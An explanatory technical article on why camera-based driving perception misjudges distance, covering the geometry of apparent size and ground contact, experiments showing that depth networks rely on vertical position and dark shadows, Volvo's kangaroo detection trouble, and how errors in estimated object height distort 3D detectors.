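# Why camera-based driving perception fails on camouflage, optical illusions and objects of unusual size

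## How a camera-based car judges what is ahead and how far away

Camera-based driving perception uses cameras and neural networks to work out what surrounds a car and how far away it is. Driver assistance systems, which steer or brake while a human remains responsible for the driving, depend on it. So does automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. The basic product of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, consists of one camera and one chip, and about 170 million vehicles carry it, according to Frost & Sullivan (2024).

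The networks learn from recorded images, and many of their failures come from scenes that differ from those recordings. For example, an object can be nearly the same colour as its background, or a flat picture can contain the same lines and shading as a real street. An object on the road can also be much larger or smaller than anything in the training data, which distorts the estimate of its distance. Distance is harder to judge than what an object is, because an image does not contain it and software has to infer it from where things appear and how large they look.

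### From image to braking

The traditional design works in stages. A camera, usually behind the windscreen, records a stream of images, and a neural network turns each image into a list of objects. This network is most often an object detector, which draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The software drops boxes that score below a set threshold, then estimates the distance to each remaining object. It does this either by geometry or with a second network that uses a single image to predict a distance for every pixel, a task called monocular depth estimation.

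Tracking then links the boxes in one image to those in the next and smooths out the jitter. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts a quantity from its previous estimate and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The Mobileye patent application *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007) uses one to steady measurements of the car in front. Tracking also yields the closing speed, which a planning stage uses along with the distance to determine whether to warn the driver, brake or steer.

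According to a 1992 Daimler-Benz study cited by Stein and colleagues, an extra half second of warning would prevent about 60% of rear-end collisions. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the gap shrinks by 10 metres in half a second.

Errors early in the chain limit every later step. Tracking can make up for the detector missing an object in one image, but if the detector misses it in every image, the planner receives no object to brake for.

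Some manufacturers are now replacing the stages with a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data into driving commands. City News Service's *Battle Lines Drawn as China Carmakers Challenge Tesla in Self-Driving* reports that the Chinese carmakers Li Auto and XPENG are making this change throughout their systems. An end-to-end network need not produce a list of objects that an engineer could inspect, but it still has to get its distance information from the same pixels.

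### What the networks compute

For years the standard network for images was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small learned filters across the whole image. A filter is a grid of weights, for example 3 × 3. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-bright edge. The sums form a new grid called a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to that map, so it can detect corners made of edges, and later layers can detect larger shapes such as wheels. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct answers for the training images.

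A CNN applies the same filter at every position, so it handles shifts by design. If a car moves ten pixels to the left in the image, its trace in the feature map also moves ten pixels to the left. But the design does not handle changes in size in the same way. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a filter that detects a small plus sign. The filter gives the same response when the sign moves, but none when the sign doubles in size, because the pattern now covers different pixels. A CNN therefore has to learn separate filters for different sizes from examples. Changes in size are common on the road, since an object's scale in the image changes whenever its distance from the camera does (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019, *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks*). A car that approaches from 100 metres to 25 becomes four times as wide and tall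 in the image.

Engineers usually respond with data augmentation, adding enlarged and shrunken copies of images to the training data, but this helps only with the range of sizes the copies cover. Altstidl and colleagues trained small networks to classify emojis, handwritten digits, traffic signs and objects in aerial photographs, at sizes from 17 to 64 pixels. Networks trained on every size generally did well. When the training data covered only a third of the sizes, none of the designs, including several built specifically to cope with scale, stayed accurate on sizes far from those in training. The networks had only two convolutional layers, so the experiment demonstrates the principle but doesn't establish an error rate for a car.

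A depth network is built much like a detector but outputs a distance for each pixel. It is often trained on data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Other depth networks learn without measured distances, from pairs of cameras or from video, by checking whether the predicted depths make one view consistent with another. A car that has to brake needs metric depth, which is given in metres. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, distinguish this from relative depth, which gives the order and proportions of distances but not their absolute size.

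Transformers have since replaced CNNs for part of this work. A transformer divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others, whereas a single CNN filter covers only a small neighbourhood. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the first widely used depth transformer reduced relative error by up to 28% compared with CNNs, and recent models commonly combine a transformer, which processes the whole scene, with convolutional layers that restore fine detail. Transformers also learn from data how large things tend to look, so their design does not solve the problem of scale either.

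### Why one image leaves the distance open

The central difficulty is that many different scenes can produce the same image, and better training cannot change this. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera shows a 1.5-metre-tall car at 50 metres as 30 pixels tall. A 15-centimetre model of the same car at 5 metres also appears 30 pixels tall. If nothing else in the image distinguishes them, no network can tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because scenes of different scale can produce identical images.

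An unknown focal length also makes distance ambiguous. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) gives a short proof. A point at sideways position X and distance Z appears at fX/Z in the image, where f is the focal length, so doubling both f and Z leaves it on the same pixel. A carmaker knows the focal length of its own lens and can rule this out, but a small, near object can still look the same as a large, distant one.

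How often depth models misjudge distance depends on the scene. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent depth models on 4,406 indoor and outdoor images. They counted an image as failed when fewer than half of its pixels had an estimated depth within about 25% of the true value. Even the best model failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of the failures across all models, the shapes were right but the whole scene was too near or too far by a common factor. Driving scenes were much easier. When it also received the camera's focal length, MoGe-3, one of the 11 models, failed on only 0.3% of images from KITTI, a well-known collection of driving recordings. Road scenes resemble one another, which probably helps, but it also means that a good score on ordinary drives is little evidence of how well a model would judge an object that does not belong on the road.

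### Two formulas for distance

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon list eight hints that people use to judge distance in a flat picture: position in the image, occlusion, texture density, converging lines, apparent size, shading, focus blur and the bluish haze over distant things. They expected only position and apparent size to be useful for judging the distance of obstacles in KITTI. Its images are too coarse for texture or blur to help, for instance, and haze matters only over kilometres.

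Apparent size is the height of the object in the image. It gives the distance as

Z = fH / h

Here Z is the distance in metres, f the focal length in pixels, H the object's true height in metres and h its apparent height in pixels. Width works equally well in place of height. The formula requires the object's true size, which a single image does not supply. A network can instead use a size prior, the typical real-world size it has learned for a class of object, such as the height of a car or an adult.

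Position in the image works through the ground contact point, the place in the image where the object meets the road. On a flat road, nearer things meet the ground lower in the picture, and the formula is

Z = fY / (y − yₕ)

where Y is the height of the camera above the road in metres, y the vertical position of the contact point and yₕ that of the horizon, both in pixels and counted downwards. The size of the object does not appear at all, so in principle the formula works for any obstacle, familiar or not. What it assumes is a flat road and a known camera angle, since the angle determines where the horizon lies in the image. The object must also stand on the road at the point that the software takes for its lower edge. All four CNNs that van Dijk and de Croon examined relied on this second cue.

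Now take the 1.5-metre car at 50 metres again, with the camera 1.4 metres above the road. The car is 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 pixels tall, and its wheels touch the road 1,000 × 1.4 / 50 = 28 pixels below the horizon. An error of one pixel has these effects:

| | Apparent size | Ground contact point |
|---|---|---|
| Correct measurement at 50 m | 30 pixels | 28 pixels |
| Result if one pixel too small | 51.7 m | 51.9 m |
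| Result if one pixel too large | 48.4 m | 48.3 m |
| Correct measurement at 100 m | 15 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Result if one pixel too small | 107.1 m | 107.7 m |
| Result if one pixel too large | 93.8 m | 93.3 m |

At 50 metres, a one-pixel error in the image changes the distance estimate by less than 2 metres, about 3.5%, which a braking system can tolerate. At twice the distance, the same one-pixel error changes the estimate by about four times as many metres, because the error grows with the square of the distance. Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003), in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, calculated such limits for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead. *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation* (Adrian, 2025), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that their error was about 5% at 44 metres and 10% at 90, which is the pattern the formula predicts.

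A false assumption can cause a much larger distance error than a one-pixel mistake. Suppose the object at 50 metres is only 1.25 metres tall and the network applies the size prior of 1.5 metres. The object fills 25 pixels, so the first formula gives 60 metres. That 10-metre error corresponds to the half second in the Daimler-Benz study. The second formula would be unaffected, but it is sensitive to the car's pitch. If the nose dips by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the road moves up by almost 9 pixels in the image, and the formula places the same object at about 73 metres. If the nose instead rises by half a degree, the result is 38 metres.

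Stein and colleagues name the same sources of error in their patent application: the lower edge of the vehicle, the position of the horizon, and roads that are not flat. To reduce these errors, they combine the two formulas. The software estimates the distance from the contact point, then uses that distance and the vehicle's width in the image to calculate its true width. For example, a car that spans 36 pixels at 50 metres must be 1.8 metres wide. Because a car's width stays the same as its distance changes, the software averages the width over many images and calculates the distance again from that average. It also corrects the horizon, partly by using the point where the lane markings converge. To find the lower edge, it looks for the dark patch under the vehicle by day and the strip of road lit by the vehicle's own headlights at night.

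This design lets the software measure each vehicle's size instead of assuming it. But after a few seconds of tracking, the filter allows the width to change only very slowly, so a contact point that was wrong from the beginning would also distort later distances. The design comes from a patent application, and Mobileye's current products may work differently.

### What stereo, motion, radar and lidar add

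A second camera lets the system measure distance without knowing the object's size or the shape of the road. Stereo matching finds the same point in both images and computes its distance as Z = fB / d, where B is the distance between the cameras and d is the point's shift between the images in pixels. With cameras 30 centimetres apart, the car at 50 metres shifts by 6 pixels. Measuring one pixel too few would give 60 metres, so stereo needs matching to a fraction of a pixel at long range. The cameras also have to stay well aligned. Matching also depends on texture in the scene, as *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020) notes, so a blank surface offers few points to match.

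Even a single camera can use motion to estimate the time to collision. As an object comes nearer, it grows in the image, and its apparent size divided by its rate of growth equals the time to collision at constant speed. If the car at 50 metres closes at 20 metres per second, its 30-pixel image grows by 12 pixels per second, and 30 / 12 gives 2.5 seconds. The object's true size cancels out of the calculation. This time is often more useful than the distance for warning a driver. However, the object grows by well under a pixel from one image to the next, so the software needs a series of images to produce a reliable estimate.

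Radar and lidar measure distance directly, from the echoes of radio waves and laser pulses. Radar can also measure closing speed. Neither has to assume an object's size or a flat road. In an interview for Automotive Engineering's *Mobileye on the Road*, Mobileye's founder recalled carmakers telling him that their radar was accurate to 20 centimetres at 100 metres and asking whether his camera could match it. He conceded that it could not, but answered that human drivers cannot either. In the table above, a one-pixel error at 100 metres puts the camera's distance estimate off by about 7 metres. Cameras are better at recognising objects. Stein and colleagues wrote in 2007 that lidar measures range well but does not determine an obstacle's type and shape, though modern lidars produce far more detailed pictures.

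### What current cars carry

Tesla is the clearest example of a manufacturer that uses cameras alone. It removed radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022, and calls the result a "camera-based Autopilot system". Whether dropping radar was wise is still disputed. Later in 2022, Tesla also began to drop the ultrasonic sensors used for parking and other short-range work. It replaced them with an occupancy network, which estimates from camera images which parts of the surrounding space are filled. Electrek (2022) quotes Tesla's promise that this network would "continue to improve rapidly over time".

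In China, the trade press also counts XPENG among the "pure vision" makers, a label that seems to refer mainly to the absence of lidar. When rumours spread that China would require additional sensors, an XPENG vice president replied that the safety document in question does not mention lidar (Gasgoo, *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar*, 2026). Most Chinese manufacturers combine cameras with lidar, according to City News Service. The contrast is sharpest among robotaxis. *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (Eastland, 2026), an opinion piece critical of Tesla, lists 8 cameras and no other sensors on Tesla's vehicle, compared with 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars on Waymo's sixth generation.

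Manufacturers publish few details about the networks inside these cars, so it is harder to establish which ones they use. City News Service briefly mentions Tesla's transformer models. Research gives a clearer picture. Ten of the 11 depth models that Jiang and colleagues tested use a vision transformer to encode the image, and the eleventh builds on a model that processes both images and text. Many such designs still include convolutional layers, so results on older, purely convolutional networks may partly apply to current cars, but each one needs checking.

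### Kinds of failure

A missed detection is a failure to report a real object. Van Dijk and de Croon caused one by pasting a fridge and a dog into street images. The depth network they tested had learned from driving scenes without such objects, and its depth map showed flat road where the fridge and dog stood. The fridge was an out-of-distribution object, meaning one unlike those in the training data. A false detection is a report of an object that is not there, and it can make a car brake hard on an empty road. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the network detect more real objects but also produces more false detections. A network can also detect a real object but place it at the wrong distance.

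Any of these can happen by accident, as when a vehicle is the same colour as the sky, but some are deliberate. An attacker can print an adversarial pattern, a texture computed to make a network give a wrong output, and fix it to a car or a sign. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the network and calculate how each change of colour alters the output. A black-box attacker lacks that access but can, for instance, try inputs and observe the outputs, or compute the pattern on a different network and hope it also works on the target.

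A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how often cars would encounter it on the road. After a crash, investigators know that the car as a whole failed, but they may be unable to say which stage was at fault. Many laboratory tests also differ from real driving because they give single images to a single network, while a car on the road can use tracking, a moving viewpoint and, in many cases, radar to correct a mistake.

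## Depth networks that ignore how large a car looks

A depth network outputs distances but does not show which cue it used. Testing it on ordinary driving images does not reveal the cue either, because an object's apparent size and vertical position in those images indicate the same distance. To identify the cue, an experimenter has to make the two indicate different distances. In 2019 van Dijk and de Croon did this by editing photographs, which they fed to four published CNNs trained on the KITTI driving recordings. MonoDepth was trained on images from two side-by-side cameras, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner on video, and Semodepth on images from camera pairs together with lidar measurements.

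### Cars with the wrong size or position

Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into free places in other images, such as an empty lane to the left of the camera. A car pasted at its original size and position had a relative distance of 1.0, which they increased in steps of 0.1 up to 3.0. They did this in three ways. In the first, the car shrank and moved up towards the horizon, as a real car would if it were farther away. In the second, it moved up but kept its size. In the third, it shrank but its wheels stayed where they were.

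The table shows this calculation for a 1.5-metre-tall car that starts 15 metres away and moves to a relative distance of 3.0. The focal length is 720 pixels and the camera is 1.65 metres above the road, which is close to KITTI's setup.

| Version | Height of the car | Wheels below the horizon | Real scene with the same geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 pixels | 79 pixels | 1.5 m tall car at 15 m |
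| Size and position changed | 24 pixels | 26 pixels | 1.5 m tall car at 45 m |
| Only position changed | 72 pixels | 26 pixels | 4.5 m tall car at 45 m |
| Only size changed | 24 pixels | 79 pixels | 0.5 m tall car at 15 m |

Van Dijk and de Croon measured the response by averaging the depth map over a flat area on the front or rear of the car, so that an error in the car's estimated length could not affect the result. The MonoDepth results cover 1,862 pairs of object and scene.

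When the car's size and position changed together, three networks' estimates stayed close to the intended distance, while LKVOLearner overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four networks' estimates still roughly followed it, though MonoDepth's scattered more. When only the size changed, none of the estimates changed, even for a car at a third of its original height.

The networks' distance estimate for the shrunken car is correct if the road is flat, because a tiny car whose wheels touch the ground at the 15-metre mark is then a toy 15 metres away (last row of the table). The experiment shows that the networks rely on the car's vertical position in the image and ignore its apparent size. People use both cues. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment by Sousa and colleagues in which the apparent size of cubes influenced how far away people judged them to be, even though the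 people did not know the cubes' true size and could also see their height in the visual field.

The greater scatter suggests that size still had some influence on MonoDepth. But if the networks had used size as a second distance cue, they should have underestimated the distance to an oversized car far up the road. Only Semodepth did, and the other three overestimated it somewhat.

A depth network that relies on position should not misjudge the distance to a small car or a child merely because they are small, whereas some detectors do depend on an expected size. But the network has to find the horizon and the point where the object touches the ground, and the rest of the experiments tested how well it does so.

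### When the camera tilts

A network can estimate the horizon's position from each image or use a fixed position learned in training. The second strategy works fairly well on KITTI because the camera is fixed to one car, so the horizon moves only with the suspension and the slope of the road.

To find out whether MonoDepth tracks the horizon or assumes it is fixed, van Dijk and de Croon compared the true horizon with the one implied by MonoDepth's distance estimates in 1,892 unedited images. They took the true horizon from KITTI's lidar data. They found MonoDepth's by extending the trend in its estimated road distances up the image to the height at which the distance became infinite. Plotting MonoDepth's horizon against the true one would give a slope of 1 if the network fully tracked the horizon and 0 if it assumed a fixed one. The slope was 0.60, so the network corrects for part of the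 camera's tilt.

The true horizon in those images moved by only about 10 pixels either way, and the correlation was a moderate 0.50. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore repeated the test by cropping a smaller window from each image at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, which imitates a pitch of 2 to 3 degrees. All four networks underestimated the shift. An earlier version of the paper, which examined MonoDepth alone, gives a slope of 0.71 for this test and a much stronger correlation of 0.92.

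With the camera from the table above, a car at 30 metres touches the road 39.6 pixels below the horizon. Suppose the horizon shifts by 10 pixels, a pitch of about 0.8 degrees, and the network corrects for 60% of it. Four pixels remain uncorrected, and the formula gives

720 × 1.65 / (39.6 + 4) ≈ 27 m, or 720 × 1.65 / (39.6 − 4) ≈ 33 m

depending on the direction. At 60 metres the same 4 pixels would give 50 or 75 metres. The longer distance results when the nose of the car dips, which it does under braking, so a network of this kind could briefly place an obstacle too far away just as the car starts to slow down.

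Shifting the window changed the estimated distances to obstacles. The shift changes a car's distance from the edge of the picture but not its distance from the horizon, so the networks apparently rely at least partly on height within the frame.

Roll, a sideways tilt of the camera, has a similar effect, but it raises objects on one side of the image and lowers those on the other. An object 30 metres away and 5 metres to the side appears 120 pixels from the centre. Two degrees of uncorrected roll move it up or down by about 4 pixels, which is enough to cause the same 3-metre error. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped windows tilted by up to 10 degrees, all four networks detected the tilt but underestimated it.

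A carmaker can correct for pitch outside the network, as the Mobileye patent application describes, or vary the camera angle in the training images. *DAPM* (2026) describes a depth network for drones, whose cameras may point straight down or tilt by 30 degrees. The network trains on images from across that range, estimates the camera's angle itself and uses that estimate to predict depth.

### Why the fridge vanished

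MonoDepth was the network that failed to detect the pasted fridge and dog. The ground contact point should work for unfamiliar objects too, so van Dijk and de Croon looked for what else MonoDepth needs to detect an obstacle.

Colour made little difference. The mean relative error on KITTI was 12.4% on normal images, 13.0% in greyscale and 12.8% with false colours. Texture and contrast mattered far more. Replacing each object with a flat patch of the average colour for its class raised the error to 24.4%. With flat but garish colours the error was 19.2%, which suggests that the contrast between neighbouring areas matters more than realistic colour.

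Next, the researchers removed the interior of a pasted car, leaving its outline. MonoDepth still filled in almost the whole car in the depth map. When they removed the bottom edge, only the sides remained, as two thin objects. Shapes unlike anything on the road could also appear as obstacles, and their estimated distance seemed to depend on the position of their lower end.

That pointed to the shadow under the car, a dark strip present in almost every KITTI image of a vehicle. Van Dijk and de Croon varied the brightness and thickness of a shape's bottom edge over 60 background images. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10%. They measured this error against MonoDepth's own estimate for a realistically textured shape, so it does not describe accuracy in metres. A white edge with about as much contrast against the road failed, so the network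 seems to depend on darkness specifically. When they painted a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, both appeared in the depth map, though the fridge was detected only up to the gap between its doors.

MonoDepth learned from data to use the same dark patch that Mobileye's engineers had chosen by hand. Nothing in its training taught it that an object without a dark base can be just as solid.

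The fridge test may exaggerate the danger somewhat. A real fridge on a road casts a shadow, but the pasted one has none, and its lighting may not match the scene. The fridge and the dog are also single examples, so they don't show how often MonoDepth would miss unfamiliar objects. The measurements with the black edge are firmer evidence that the shadow matters, but they come from only one of the four networks.

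### Volvo's kangaroos

In 2017 Volvo reported a problem on real roads that looks much like an error in the ground contact point. The company had developed its large-animal detection in Sweden, with moose in mind, and wanted to extend it to Australia. Kangaroo collisions there number more than 20,000 a year and lead to over 75 million Australian dollars in insurance claims, according to motorists' association figures cited by Volvo. A Volvo team began filming kangaroos near Canberra in 2015. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* reports that after 18 months of study the company still had no reliable way to detect them. David Pickett, technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the broadcaster ABC that "when it's in the air it actually looks like it's further away", and that the animal looks closer when it lands.

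Just Auto and ITS International both attribute the Volvo system's trouble with kangaroos to its use of the road as a reference point. Gilboy, in *Volvo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Understand Kangaroos*, adds that the system judged an animal's distance by where it appeared to stand. Moose stay on the ground, so the Swedish tests never exposed this weakness.

The geometry bears this out. Take a camera 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 20 metres away with its feet half a metre off the ground. The feet are then only 0.9 metres below the camera, and the line of sight that passes them meets the road further on, at

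20 × 1.4 / 0.9 ≈ 31 m

Software that treats the feet as the point of contact with the ground would report 31 metres. The estimate is 56% too long at any distance and with any focal length. If the feet were a full metre up, the estimate would be 70 metres. An animal falls half a metre in about a third of a second, so the estimate would shrink by 11 metres during the landing, as if the kangaroo were rushing at the car at roughly 35 metres per second. Gilboy describes this impression of rapid approach and retreat. The animal's apparent size, by contrast, hardly depends on whether its feet are on the ground.

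It is uncertain how closely this matches Volvo's software, because the company described only a ground reference and its algorithm is not public. According to The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017), the camera identifies an animal by comparing its shape with a database, and radar measures the distance. Volvo's announcement also describes a combination of radar and camera. A hop should not disturb a radar measurement of distance. The ground-reference and radar accounts could both be true if, for example, the software used the camera's estimate to decide which radar echo belonged to the animal, but Volvo has not confirmed this.

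The Truth About Cars also says that a kangaroo's constantly changing outline makes it hard to recognise, so distance may have been only part of the problem. Just Auto reports that the trouble occurred in XC90 prototypes under test. The case supports the explanation based on the geometry of the contact point, but it doesn't show whether a neural network made the error.

### Transformers and larger models

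The 2023 blog post *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeated the experiments on DPT, an early depth transformer. DPT still used the ground contact point, but less heavily than MonoDepth, and apparent size contributed to its accuracy. Neither network could follow a change in distance from size alone. DPT tracked the horizon better when the window moved up or down. It also detected the fridge without a shadow, and adding one did not noticeably improve the result.

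Both networks still failed to reliably detect a thin horizontal piece of a car, such as the edge of the roof. When only the inner part of a car remained in the picture, both placed it 2 to 4 metres further away than the whole car, as would be expected if they treated the raised lower edge as the point where the car touches the road.

The evidence from larger models is less direct. Jiang and colleagues used images of tabletop scenes that a robot arm had filmed twice from the same positions, once with objects on the table and once without. With the objects present, 10 of their 11 depth models estimated the overall scale more accurately, and the average failure rate fell from 49% to 30%. The improvement was almost the same when measured on the background alone, so the objects helped the models judge the distance of the entire scene. The models may have relied on the objects' familiar sizes,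 but the objects also added edges and texture to an otherwise bare table, and a tabletop scene is very different from a road.

*Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) digitally enlarged part of an image to test whether familiar objects fix the scale of a model's depth predictions. The camera does not move in such a zoom, so the true distances stay the same, but many models predicted shorter ones. A response of 0 means that predicted depth did not change, and 1 means that it shrank in full proportion to the zoom. Depth Pro's response was 0.38 on objects of familiar size and 0.36 on surfaces such as walls and roads. The small version of Depth Anything V2 scored 1.07 and 1.01. The paper concludes that familiar objects do not fix the scale.

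However, this is weak evidence about size versus position, because a zoom enlarges a car and its distance below the horizon by the same factor. If the focal length in the formulas is left unchanged, both give the same, shorter distance. Metric3D v2, which receives the correct focal length, kept its distances almost constant, and that result is more useful for cars.

Nearly all of Jiang and colleagues' models use a version of DINO, a general-purpose image network, as their vision transformer, so the cues in DINO also matter. *DepthCues* (2024), a set of tests for cues such as occlusion, shadow, texture and size, found that human-like depth cues emerge in DINOv2. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) sorted the features most relevant to depth into three groups: converging lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. However, a network can contain a cue and make little use of it.

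Misleading size or vertical position can also fool vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked 11 of these models which of two objects in a rendered scene was closer to the camera, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in 94.4% of cases when both cues agreed with the true depth, in 50.2% when size was misleading and in 42.8% when vertical position was. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell to 7.4% when position was misleading. Position influenced eight of the 11 models more than size did.

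Zou and Marttinen applied a simple classifier to Qwen's internal representations of the two objects and recovered the correct order in 99.0% of the cases with misleading position. The representations therefore contained the correct order, but Qwen's answers followed the height of the objects in the picture. The effect was much smaller in real photographs, where Qwen answered correctly in 75.0% of the cases with misleading position.

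The vision-language models in *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) do not ignore size. In a simulated tunnel, the models that relied on size gave fewer correct answers as the farther object grew larger than the nearer one. These models also pick the closer of two objects, whereas a depth network outputs metres, so the results apply only loosely to depth networks. Still, the preference for vertical position clearly extends beyond four CNNs from the 2010s.

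### Training data or network design

Van Dijk and de Croon did not settle why the networks ignore apparent size, but they named two likely causes. The training images may vary too little, and CNNs are designed to handle shifts in an object's position but not changes in its scale.

In *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2021) conjectured that a network can learn from almost every driving image that lower in the image means nearer, but can learn other depth cues from far fewer images. They introduced data grafting, which replaces a horizontal band of one training image with the matching band of another and sometimes swaps the upper and lower parts, so that road can end up above sky. The network trains on pairs of images from side-by-side cameras. Matching points in each pair shift only sideways, so the cut does not disturb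 the comparison between the two images.

Grafting alone reduced the mean relative error on KITTI from 10.7% to 10.2%. Erasing random rectangles, a common way to vary training images, gave 11.5%. The full system, trained only on KITTI, also did better on indoor images, with an error of 24.7% against 29.8% for the network it built on, after correcting for overall scale. But that system included other improvements, so the gain cannot be attributed to grafting alone. The results show that weakening the link between height and depth helps a CNN, but Peng and colleagues did not repeat the test with pasted cars, so they don't show whether the CNN then began to use size.

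*Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) used a related method, cropping and rearranging training images so that the lower part was not always close to the camera. Its network did better on walls, where depth can change abruptly. It still failed to detect vehicles accurately at night, and on a wet road it estimated a depth for the reflection of a lamppost.

As for the second cause, the weakness that Altstidl and colleagues found in small CNNs largely disappeared when the training data covered all sizes. Also, a CNN filter responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image, so the network has to get vertical position from something else, such as the image borders. The design by itself therefore does not favour position over size.

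DPT, a transformer, relied on position less than MonoDepth did, even though it receives the position of each patch as part of its input. DPT had first trained on a large collection of images from many different cameras. Zou and Marttinen found a similar imbalance in ordinary photographs, mostly of rooms. Among pairs of objects at clearly different heights in the image, the lower one was nearer in 76.3% of cases, while among pairs of clearly different apparent size, the larger one was nearer in only 58.1%. A network of any design could learn from such images to rely more on position, though Zou and Marttinen caution that the figures do not establish the cause.

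Most of this evidence favours the training data as the main cause. Comparing DPT with MonoDepth cannot show whether training data or architecture matters more, because the two networks differ in both, and the version of DPT tested begins with a CNN. Separating the causes would require training a CNN and a transformer on the same images, then testing both with the same pasted-in cars.

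## Objects larger, smaller or stranger in shape than the training data

Monocular 3D object detectors use a single image to place a three-dimensional box around each object, with a position, a size and a heading. Unlike the depth networks in the previous section, which mostly ignored how large a car looks, many of these detectors find an object's distance by estimating its real height and comparing that with its height in the image. A hopping kangaroo would disturb such a detector less than it would those depth networks, but the detector's distances are only as accurate as its learned expectations of object size.

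### How an error in height becomes an error in distance

The cost of a wrong height follows from the apparent-size formula, Z = fH / h. The carmaker knows the focal length f, and a detector can measure the height in the image h fairly well, so both can count as fixed. If the estimated real height H is wrong by dH, the distance is wrong by f × dH / h. Since f / h equals Z / H, this becomes

dZ = Z × dH / H

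The estimated distance is therefore off by the same percentage as the height. For a 1.5-metre-tall car at 60 metres, an error of 0.1 metres in height changes the estimated distance by 60 × 0.1 / 1.5 = 4 metres. At 15 metres, the same error changes it by 1 metre.

People vary in height far more than cars do. If a detector takes a 1.1-metre-tall child at 20 metres for a 1.7-metre adult, it places the child at

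20 × 1.7 / 1.1 ≈ 31 m

A car at 50 km/h covers the extra 11 metres in about 0.8 seconds. Even a detector that partly recognised the child's build and estimated a height of 1.4 metres would place the child 25 metres away.

Tracking does not average out this error, because the wrong height multiplies every distance by the same factor. It also multiplies the closing speed, so a car driving at 50 km/h towards a standing child would measure that speed as 77 km/h. The two errors cancel when distance is divided by speed, so the time to collision is still correct, at 1.4 seconds. A system that uses time to collision to decide when to brake is therefore less affected than one that uses distance.

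Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, call this effect error amplification. In their plots, changing a detected car's height by 0.1 metres shifted its estimated distance by as much as 4 metres. Their detector, GUPNet, estimates the resulting uncertainty in distance. It first draws a two-dimensional box around the object, which gives h, then uses the features inside the box to estimate the object's real height and the uncertainty of that height, σ. The formula converts σ into a distance uncertainty of fσ / h. GUPNet also learns a correction to the distance, with its own uncertainty, and converts the combined uncertainty into a confidence score that falls as the uncertainty grows.

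For example, an uncertainty of 5 centimetres in the height of a 1.5-metre car produces an uncertainty in its estimated distance of 0.5 metres at 15 metres and 2 metres at 60. Without its learned correction, GUPNet's rule gives confidences of 0.61 and 0.14 respectively.

Lu and colleagues tested the design on cars in KITTI, using average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises with correct detections and falls with false ones. On cases of moderate difficulty, a version that learned its confidence directly scored 13.5, and adding the height formula raised this only to 13.6. The score rose to 15.7 when the uncertainty in height also fed into the confidence, and then to 16.5 when the training schedule also delayed the distance task until the height estimates had stabilised.

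These scores look poor partly because the test is strict. The volume shared by the predicted and true boxes must be at least 70% of the volume they cover together. For a 4-metre-long car seen from behind, a box of exactly the right shape fails if it is more than about 0.7 metres too near or too far. At 30 metres, a height error of 3.5 centimetres is enough to misplace the box by that distance.

A planner can use GUPNet's uncertainty to give a distance estimate less weight, but the uncertainty does not correct the estimate. Lu and colleagues' examples of high uncertainty show hidden or distant cars. They did not test objects of unusual size, for which a network could give a wrong distance with low uncertainty. *GUPNet++* (2023), a later version, still aims to reduce the same amplification.

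### German cars and American cars

Even ordinary cars can be larger or smaller than the ones a detector was trained on if its training data came from another country. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained two 3D detectors on each of five driving datasets and tested them on the others. One dataset, KITTI, was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, and most of the other recordings come from American cities. Both detectors used only lidar, so the experiment separates what a network learns about size from the difficulty of measuring distance in camera images.

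The table gives the results of one of the detectors, PointRCNN, for unobstructed cars within 30 metres in Waymo's American dataset.

| Version of the detector | AP on Waymo cars |
|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI | 11.9 |
| Same, with the average size difference added to each predicted box | 16.2 |
| Trained on KITTI, then on KITTI scenes with cars rescaled to American averages | 53.3 |
| Trained on KITTI, then on 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
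| Trained on KITTI, with the true size substituted for each detected car | 77.1 |
| Trained on Waymo | 85.3 |

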